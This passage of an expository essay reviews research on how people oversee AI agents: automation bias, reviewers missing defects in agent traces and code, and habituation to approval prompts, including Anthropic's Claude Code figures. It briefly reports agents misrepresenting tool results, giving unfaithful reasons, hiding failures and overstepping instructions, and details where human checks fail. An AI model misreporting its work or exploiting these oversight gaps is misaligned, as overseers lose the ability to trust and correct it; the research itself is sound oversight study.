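Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a reason for these mixed results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain by checking, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easier than working out the answer alone. In their five studies, with 731 participants in total, people solved mazes with an AI that suggested the exit. When a maze was hard, highlighting the AI's route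 reduced over-reliance, because people could follow the line and see whether it crossed a wall. In easy mazes, where people could find the exit themselves, the highlighting made little difference. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

A simple calculation shows how this could apply to payments. Checking is worthwhile for the reviewer if:

chance of an error × chance that the check reveals it × cost of a missed error to the reviewer > effort of checking

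Suppose that 2% of proposals are wrong, a proper check catches 60% of these, and the clerk expects a missed error to cause four hours of personal trouble. The check then saves the clerk an average of 2.9 minutes. If it takes five minutes, the clerk has a reason to skip it, even though the company could lose thousands of pounds. If the screen shows the bank account on the invoice next to the one used for previous payments, and this cuts the check to one minute, the check becomes worthwhile for the clerk. A paragraph explaining why the agent considers the invoice valid would give the clerk more to read without making the account number easier to check.

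### Accepting takes less work than rejecting

An organisation may also make rejecting an answer more work than accepting it. In the 2025 experiment *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to review AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. They varied the quality of the first three suggestions, the financial incentive and whether people who flagged an error also had to correct it. Having to correct errors reduced people's engagement and made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A clerk who can approve a payment with one click but must justify every rejection in writing faces a similar incentive.

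Beck and colleagues found that people's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did. People sceptical of AI found more errors and were more accurate, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so making a trusting reviewer more sceptical might not produce the same benefit.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, their 2026 paper, reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give correct answers to some puzzles and wrong answers to others.

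People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when its answer was right, and 15 points less accurate when its answer was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved their performance, but wrong advice still harmed it.

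The comparison with people working alone shows that bad advice led people to get puzzles wrong that they would otherwise have solved. "Surrender" may still be too strong a word, because participants had no warning that the researchers had tampered with the chatbot, and trusting a tool that usually gets short puzzles right can be sensible. The experiments show that people skipped a check they were able to do, but not that the same people would check so little when approving a large payment.

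### When people reject good advice

Other experiments have found the opposite error. *Algorithm Aversion*, a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, reported that people lost confidence in a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In one task, participants forecast how well business students would perform. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how accurate they were. All participants then chose whether their earnings would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

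Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people often prefer advice from an algorithm. Participants estimated a quantity, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their estimate. Everyone saw the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

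weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 70 kilograms, receives advice of 90 and settles on 80 has moved halfway towards the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.5. People generally gave more weight to the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoided an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues found that people preferred algorithms. These findings are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen how the algorithm performed. Their preference also weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Reviewers who see an agent make mistakes are therefore likely to rely on it too little. If its mistakes remain hidden, as they may when a fraudulent payment looks normal, reviewers lack that reason to doubt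 it.

The type of task can also affect whether people rely on a recommendation. Studies reviewed by Romeo and Conti suggest that people trust machines with calculation and other people with social or ethical judgements. But this rule doesn't predict reliance well in financial decisions, which can involve both. Klingbeil and colleagues found that players in a trust game that imitated financial cooperation relied more on advice labelled as AI-generated, even when it contradicted other information they had.

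People may also accept advice selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in a 2023 paper with three Dutch experiments about whether to renew teachers' contracts. In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher if the teacher's name suggested a Moroccan background, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc called this selective adherence.

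The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find the same pattern, so the paper's evidence of selective adherence comes only from the public. The experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and the researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias.

None of Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's three experiments found automation bias, but they used a narrower test than most of the medical studies. They measured whether people followed an algorithm more than a human expert who gave the same advice. If people followed bad advice from both equally often, this test would find no automation bias. A company deciding whether its clerks can catch a payment agent's mistakes would learn more from how often the clerks accept wrong proposals than from whether they would have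 trusted a human colleague as much.

### Whether expertise protects people

Experts often resist wrong advice better than novices, but they still accept a good deal of it. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

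| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In a study of mammogram readings, doctors with different levels of experience were almost equally accurate when the automated suggestion was right, so a manager who saw only those cases could not tell which doctors would catch an error. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group did best but still misjudged more than half of the mammograms. The researchers had built up the doctors' trust before introducing errors, so these rates may not apply to hospitals. Clinicians may accept fewer errors in routine practice. In a study cited in *Black Box Warning*, they accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to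 unnecessary treatment.

Specialist training seems to help when it gives people their own grounds for judging a case. Kücking and colleagues tested 210 nurses and physicians who assessed wounds with AI support. Romeo and Conti report that those with wound-care training, and those with better initial diagnoses, agreed with fewer wrong recommendations. Seniority does not guarantee this benefit. Keding and Meissner found that AI advice led senior executives making research investments to overestimate the AI's reliability. One study by Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

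Experts can also reject good advice. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, national security professionals gave less weight to algorithmic advice than members of the public did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Experts' opinion of a system may not predict whether they will follow it. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists rated advice labelled as AI lower in quality than the same advice labelled as human, but still relied on it.

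General training in AI offers no reliable protection either. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT for six written cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. One group received correct recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

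The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of this difference may exist because correct recommendations helped the first group. The trial also cannot show how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone. Some knowledge of AI may increase over-reliance. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate amount were the most likely to rely on AI too much. Those with very little tended to avoid it, and those with the most relied on it more appropriately.

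## What reviewers miss in an agent's work

Most experiments described so far gave people a single recommendation to accept or reject. An AI agent usually hands over a finished piece of work, such as a queued payment, a closed alert or a block of code. It also provides an action trace, the record it shows of its plan, steps, tool use and stated reasons. Research on how people review such work has mostly involved coding and web tasks, where researchers can tell whether the agent got it right.

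### What an action trace leaves out

Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, produces a typical trace of an agent's work. While the agent operates a web browser for the user, the system displays the planned steps, describes each action and stores screenshots. It shows a summary with the final answer at the end.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use this system for several errands at once. One participant was ordering pizza and side dishes. The log showed that the agent had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket in the browser held only two.

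Another task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of the people affected noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

The agent also didn't tick the box to claim Washington State residency, which affected the family's price. Only two people noticed. A list of actions is poorly suited to revealing this kind of mistake because it doesn't include actions the agent didn't take.

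The entries that do appear can be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents misrepresented tool results, gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or produced reports that concealed failures. A full trace is also long, since it can include the agent's reasoning, tool choices, tool inputs and exchanges with other agents. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped or gave up on the displayed reasoning because it took too much time or attention. One thought that following it closely would turn them from a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

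An agent's trace is more useful for deciding what to check than for proving that the work is right. For tasks on live websites, the review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists stronger evidence, such as the state of the account afterwards, a receipt or an independent query. If a payment agent's trace contains the line "supplier details verified", the clerk has only the agent's claim that it checked them. The company's record of earlier payments to that supplier is separate evidence, provided the agent can't change it.

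### Plans and tests as stand-ins for the work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee coding agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They did most of their checking afterwards, using shortcuts they had developed.

As a shortcut, some developers judged the work by the agent's plan, which was much shorter than the code and which they had often helped write. But a good plan is evidence of good work only if the agent followed it. One developer who relied on plans also described agents making an important technical decision, then forgetting it hours later and making a different one.

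*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a user who approves an agent's high-level plan cannot catch an error in the specific values the agent later enters. For example, a clerk might approve a plan to match an invoice, look up the supplier's account and queue the payment. If the agent then swaps two digits of the account number, every step of the plan will still look correct.

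Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. Test results are quicker to read than code, but several developers recognised that relying on them works only if the tests are good. One argued that good enough tests would make reading the code unnecessary, though it is hard to know whether tests are good enough. If an agent misunderstands a requirement and writes both the code and the tests, both can reflect the same misunderstanding, and the tests will pass.

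Some developers skimmed summaries for anything odd, and some trusted the agent when they didn't know the technology. One developer reviewed every line of a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, thought the code "looked legit", and released it. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents make different mistakes, but two agents that read the same forged invoice may both accept it.

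Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the workload, and the interviews support that view. Agents produced a lot of code, and developers found it harder to understand than their own. They also had to review the code again after each fix they requested, in case the agent had changed something else. Some still checked closely when it mattered, including one developer who read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system.

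Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company as the researchers, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks. Interviews also can't show how many defects the shortcuts let through.

### Where a check breaks down

An experiment with known defects gives a better idea of what reviewers miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could submit it. The instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

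The researchers controlled what the agent produced:

| Condition | Agent's code | Automatic checks | How a person could find the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Pass | There was none to find |
| Silent defect | Wrong | Pass | By reading the code closely or testing the requirement it broke |
| Visible failure | Wrong | Fail | From the failed check and the comment that came with it |

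Each participant completed two rounds of three tasks and met all three conditions in each round. In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds. The silent defect was that the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. The researchers traced what people did in each task, and their counts show where the other 43 reviews failed:

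| How far the review got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Found and fixed the defect | 28 |

People did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, so lack of effort alone does not explain most of the failures. In 29 of the 43 failures, the person never tested a specific requirement. Asking the agent to "check" its own code counted as a general check, because it left the agent to decide what might be wrong. One successful participant noticed that the supplied example passed without testing whether the code ignored capitalization, which the task required, and then tested it.

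Participants resolved 27.8% of silent defects in the first round (10 of 36) and 51.4% in the second (18 of 35). They did extra checks in about 91% of tasks in both rounds, but recognised the defect more often in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on. Because everyone received this feedback, the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice.

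Some defects were also much harder to find than others. Nine of 12 people resolved the missing refunds, but only one of 12 resolved a defect that made a timetable program merge two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

### Confidence is a poor guide to detection

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when participants had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. The gap was only slightly larger in the second round, even though participants had seen their earlier results.

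A company might ask its reviewers to rate their confidence and send only the doubtful cases to a second person. In this experiment, sending on cases rated 3 or below would have given the second person only nine of the 43 failures to review.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when Dissanayake and colleagues compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a full point higher for the one they resolved. People who gave themselves high ratings in general did not check more than those who gave themselves low ratings, so a manager could not use the ratings to tell which clerk is more careful.

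Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time was probably spent repairing the code, so giving every reviewer five more minutes would not necessarily produce the same improvement. Successful reviewers also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that measured diligence by clicks and keystrokes could therefore rate its best reviewers as inactive. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish successful reviews from failed ones.

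More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though these rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect, which suggests that a company choosing reviewers should expect skill in the task to matter more than experience with agents.

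### Whether a visible failure makes people more careful

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several said it took something going wrong for them to notice that they weren't checking the AI's work. One said that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The experiment could test whether the effect of this kind of shock lasts, because some participants encountered a silent defect soon after a visible failure.

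People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came in the next task, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when they first completed a task in which the agent's code was correct. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. This result fits the idea that a single success is enough to restore people's trust.

The evidence is thin, though. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from only six, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. The success rate of one in 11 is also lower than the explanation predicts. When the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, people resolved about 39%. If the failure made them careful only for a short time, their success rate should have fallen back to roughly that level, or about four tasks in 11. Chance or some other difference between the groups may therefore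 have exaggerated the effect.

### Why a reasonable process persuades people

A shorter summary might help reviewers when a full trace is too long. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three designs with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier study. Each person judged whether an agent had answered web research questions correctly. One design showed the agent's steps as a flowchart, and another was a short text with links to supporting screenshots. The third was a specification listing the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

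People recognized only 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, compared with 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each design had its own questions, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. People's comments give a clearer idea of why they accepted wrong answers. They often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable or logical, or that they would have done much the same themselves.

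This test works for some errors. One participant realised from a missing step that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, as the question required. But it works poorly when the agent takes the right step and carries it out badly. An agent that visits the correct website and misreads the price will leave the same outline as one that reads it correctly.

A sensible outline is weak evidence that an agent's answer is right, because many wrong answers would have one too. A matching amount on an invoice is weak evidence for the same reason. The reviewer learns little from the outline, but may feel they have followed the work from beginning to end.

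Supporting evidence can reassure people in a similar way. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because the screen showed evidence for each criterion they could think of, and some did not open all the screenshots. The specification left out the agent's process, but people using it took longer and went back to the full trace more often than with the other designs, because they had lost track of how the agent had reached its answer.

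### A clearer trace can raise confidence without catching more errors

In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it took the reviewer to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with this interface and four with an ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

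| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new interface, but they made only two more correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either interface. Both extra correct judgements came from right answers that people no longer rejected, so the false rejection rate fell from 8% to zero.

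The rise in confidence is the more worrying result, although it is based on 11 missed errors in each condition, and the effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. The green ticks may have contributed, as the researchers suggest. They prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, so reviewers saw a green tick even where the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement. The new layout made the agent's claims easier to read but did not test them. Explanations of AI advice can similarly make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is right.

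Participants also tended to check what was easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic, and then missed an error elsewhere. The comparison may understate the benefit of the new interface because many people redid the task themselves in the browser, which would help them equally in both conditions. Several said they would not do this in everyday life.

### What supervisors notice while an agent works

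A person who watches the agent can see the pages it visits and could in principle notice what the trace omits. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied this with websites designed to manipulate their users, for example with pre-ticked boxes. Twenty-two people each completed eight tasks alone and supervised eight other tasks by watching recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. They could pause the recording, or skip the rest if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

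Supervisors avoided several kinds of manipulation more often than people working alone, largely because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they didn't notice manipulation more often. People reported seeing nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several supervisors had looked only at the product the agent selected, and one "did not even see other ones". This may be partly because supervisors watched recordings, so they couldn't scroll down a page or open another tab.

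Supervision also took effort. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, and eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and one of them assumed it had picked the cheapest product. Tang and colleagues argue that working out the agent's intentions left people less attention for the website. Participants were happy to let an agent fill in forms and search for information, but wanted to make important financial decisions themselves.

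*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, compares ways for people to oversee agents that operate a computer.

### How far this applies to payments and alerts

The percentages from these experiments are unlikely to hold in an accounts department or a security team. In the coding experiment, four of every six tasks contained a defect, and in the last web study half of the answers were wrong. A clerk whose payment agent is wrong 2% of the time has much less reason to expect an error, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But the participants were doing unfamiliar tasks with little at stake, and one gave this as a reason for not trying hard. An experienced clerk who knows the suppliers and is accountable for the money might do better.

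The reasons for the failures probably apply to other work better than the rates do. A clerk who confirms that an invoice has a valid format and a matching total has made a general check, much like a programmer who reruns the supplied example. Refunds could go missing from an accounts system in much the same way as they did in the coding experiment. In both kinds of work, the reviewer has to ask which error the earlier checks could have missed, and then look for it.

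Errors are harder to look for in payments than in code. A programmer can invent a charge and a refund, run the program and see whether the total is zero, as often as necessary and at no risk. A clerk can't send a real payment to find out who receives it, and instead has to compare the account number with an independent record or phone the supplier on a known number, which takes longer and involves other people. A forger can also find out what a company usually checks and make sure the invoice passes, whereas the researchers did not design their coding defects to get past a particular reviewer.

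Security analysts may also get less feedback than participants in the coding experiment, who learned after three tasks which of their solutions had failed and did better in the next round. A clerk may hear about a wrong payment when the supplier complains, but an analyst who agrees to close an alert about a real intrusion may never find out about the mistake. The first-round figure of 28% may therefore be a closer parallel for alerts than the second-round figure of 51%, if either applies.

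Missing evidence is also a bigger problem for the analyst. Participants in the web studies wanted to know when the agent had looked for something and failed to find it. Suppose a security agent reports no other suspicious logins for an employee's account. It may have searched a month of records and found nothing, searched only the past hour, or received an empty result because the logging system was down. These cases call for different decisions, but the trace can show the same reassuring line for all of them. The analyst can tell them apart only by seeing which records the agent searched, for what period, and whether the search worked.

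## Why repeated approval prompts lose their effect

An approval prompt stops the agent until someone answers, so a clerk cannot overlook a payment the way an analyst can overlook a closed alert. But the clerk can still approve it without reading the prompt, and tends to do so more often as prompts accumulate. Psychologists call this habituation: a person responds less to a signal as it is repeated.

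### From reading to reflex

Suppose a payment agent shows a clerk every approval request in the same grey box. On Monday the clerk reads the supplier's name, the amount and the account number. The next few boxes look almost identical and turn out to be fine, so the clerk starts to skim. By Friday the clerk recognises the box by its shape and approves the request before reading the account number.

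*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) uses a theory from neurobiology to explain why repeated warnings lose their effect. The first time people see a warning, they form a mental model of it. When a similar warning appears, the brain unconsciously compares it with the model, and if they match, people rely on the model and look less closely at the warning. Each repetition makes the model more stable. A period without the warning weakens the model, so attention partly recovers. A warning that looks new also attracts attention again.

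The clerk may miss a fraudulent payment because it appears in the same grey box as the others. Vance and colleagues summarise an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people answered the same dialog box many times in quick succession. When its text changed, only 14% noticed immediately.

Fatigue makes a clerk worse at everything, including reading a prompt they have never seen before, while habituation weakens their attention to familiar prompts. A habituated clerk may be wide awake and read an unusual letter carefully, yet still approve a familiar prompt without reading it.

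People can also decide to stop reading prompts for good reasons. A clerk who has checked 300 payments and found no errors may conclude that the next check isn't worth a minute. Changing the prompt's colour would not affect that decision, but news of a fraud might. Hospitals and software companies often call all of these causes "alert fatigue" or "approval fatigue", although rest helps with only some of them.

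### Brain scans and a field experiment

In an earlier brain-imaging study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning. This result doesn't show whether the response returns after a night's sleep, which matters for someone who approves payments every day.

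Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Participants saw each of 40 security warnings four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others changed between showings, for example by gaining a red background or a symbol. The researchers also added new pictures every day to separate habituation from fatigue, since a tired person would respond less to new pictures as well as repeated ones.

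People's eyes came to rest on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. People habituated more slowly to the changing warnings, but these did not produce the stronger overnight recovery that the researchers had predicted. Fewer eye movements don't prove worse decisions, since people who know where to look need fewer of them.

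Prompts can lose their effect even if people see only a handful each day. In the researchers' second experiment, which measured decisions, people installed apps on their own phones for three weeks and saw an average of fewer than five warnings a day about the permissions those apps requested. They heeded the warnings much less as the weeks passed, though the decline was smaller for people whose warnings changed in appearance. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) puts the benefit of slight changes in appearance at 20 percent.

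### Warnings that people heed

Repeated warnings don't always fail. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used data from the Firefox and Chrome browsers to study 25,405,944 security warnings that people saw during normal browsing. They measured how often people clicked through, meaning that they dismissed the warning and went on to the website:

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
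|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's identity (an SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded every type of warning except Chrome's SSL warning. The warnings about harmful software and fake sites filled the page, and nearly all of them were correct. SSL warnings often appear because a legitimate site has a badly configured certificate, the digital document that proves its identity, so people who ignore them often come to no harm.

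People clicked through SSL warnings more often in Chrome than in Firefox, partly because the browsers handled repeat visits differently. Firefox remembered a person's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome warned them again on every visit. Someone who left one suspect site but visited another nine times would click through one of two warnings in Firefox and nine of ten in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, so its click-through rate excluded warnings that people would probably have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this blocking could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

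"Alice in Warningland", a 2013 study of browser security warnings, found signs of habituation in Chrome. The most common SSL error, a certificate from an unknown issuer, made up 56% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and people clicked through 81.8% of them. They clicked through only 57.4% of the rarer warnings about expired certificates. They were also slower to do so, with half of the clicks coming within 2.7 seconds, compared with about 1.7 seconds for the common error. But a site with an unknown issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so regular visitors expect it, and some of the fast clicks may have been decisions they had already made about the site.

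Requiring more clicks to dismiss a warning seemed to help little. Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks to dismiss, and 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. People dismissed Chrome's malware warning, which took two clicks, more often than Firefox's, which took one. A company that adds an "Are you sure?" box after each approval may only get an extra click from a clerk who has already decided.

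Approval prompts are more like the SSL warnings than the successful warnings. If a payment agent is wrong 2% of the time and asks for approval of every payment, 49 out of 50 prompts concern a payment that should go ahead. A clerk who reviews these prompts learns that they rarely signal a problem.

### What clinical alerts add

Doctors and nurses receive similar interruptions from electronic health records, such as a reminder that a patient is due for a vaccine or a warning that two drugs interact. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared two explanations for why clinicians dismiss so many of these alerts. One was habituation to a particular alert over time, and the other was overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to pick out what is relevant.

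In one study, 112 primary care clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept each one, which would lower an acceptance rate of 20% to 14%. Acceptance also fell by about 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw had no detectable effect on acceptance.

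These results fit overload better than habituation. To test for habituation, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders and looked for an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed this pattern, and its acceptance probably fell because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

This doesn't rule out habituation. Six reminders are a small sample, and clinicians who received thousands of alerts a year may have been used to the format before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study by Embi and Leonard in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Habituation and the number of uninformative alerts both seem to be reasons people stop responding.

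Many dismissals are also sensible. A clinician may know something about the patient that the record doesn't contain. Clinicians dismissed 87.9% of a reminder's repeats for the same patient if they had dismissed it the first time, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it. This suggests that many were standing by an earlier judgement, although clinicians who dismiss everything would help produce the same pattern. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant described quickly closing an alert about resuscitation because it appeared just as they opened a patient's chart for another purpose, when updating that information was "not a priority".

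### What a high approval rate shows

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed data on approval prompts for agents. The figures are its own, and it released many of them to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check called auto mode.

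Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. The company argues that such a high rate suggests many users click through by reflex.

They may well do so, but the approval rate cannot show it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are harmful. A perfect reviewer rejects those 10 and approves 99% of the requests. A reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. A third reviewer might reject 10 sound requests at random, let every harmful one through, and also approve 99%. The share of requests that a reviewer approves is:

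1 − (error rate × detection rate) − ((1 − error rate) × false rejection rate)

When harmful requests are rare, catching them barely changes the total. Only the detection rate distinguishes the perfect reviewer, who catches all 10, from the other two, who catch none. To calculate that rate, a company has to know which requests were harmful, for example by planting some itself.

Review times can be a sign that reviewers are paying less attention, and they are easier to measure than how often reviewers catch bad requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviewers who take less and less time while approving the same share of requests, or who spend no longer on complicated requests than on simple ones. But people also get faster with practice, so these patterns are better used as a reason to test whether reviewers catch bad requests than as a substitute for testing it.

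### When Anthropic planted a dangerous command

Anthropic measured detection in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

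Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered at least 50 prompts. Either habituation or fatigue would produce this decline. Differences between testers may also have contributed, because someone who clicks through prompts quickly will reach 50 sooner than someone who reads them.

Repetition during the session cannot explain most of the missed commands, since testers already approved about 83% of them near the start. Some may already have been used to such prompts from earlier work. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and approving the command never ran it. Developers protecting their company's database might do better. The experiment gives good evidence that an approval can mean very little, but it doesn't show how often professionals miss dangerous commands in their own work.

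The 89% figure also warrants caution. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, an earlier version of the automated check missed 17%. The company advised against replacing careful human review with the check for high-stakes systems.

### What experienced users do

Some people respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled. A company may believe that someone approves each command when its developers have turned off some or all of the prompts.

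People also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic found new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. But more experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

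Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to stepping in when something needs correcting. If so, experienced users stopped reading prompts for a reason and now supervise the agent in another way. But the data don't show whether the interruptions caught serious errors. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would create more reasons to interrupt it.

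### Approving a plan or a batch

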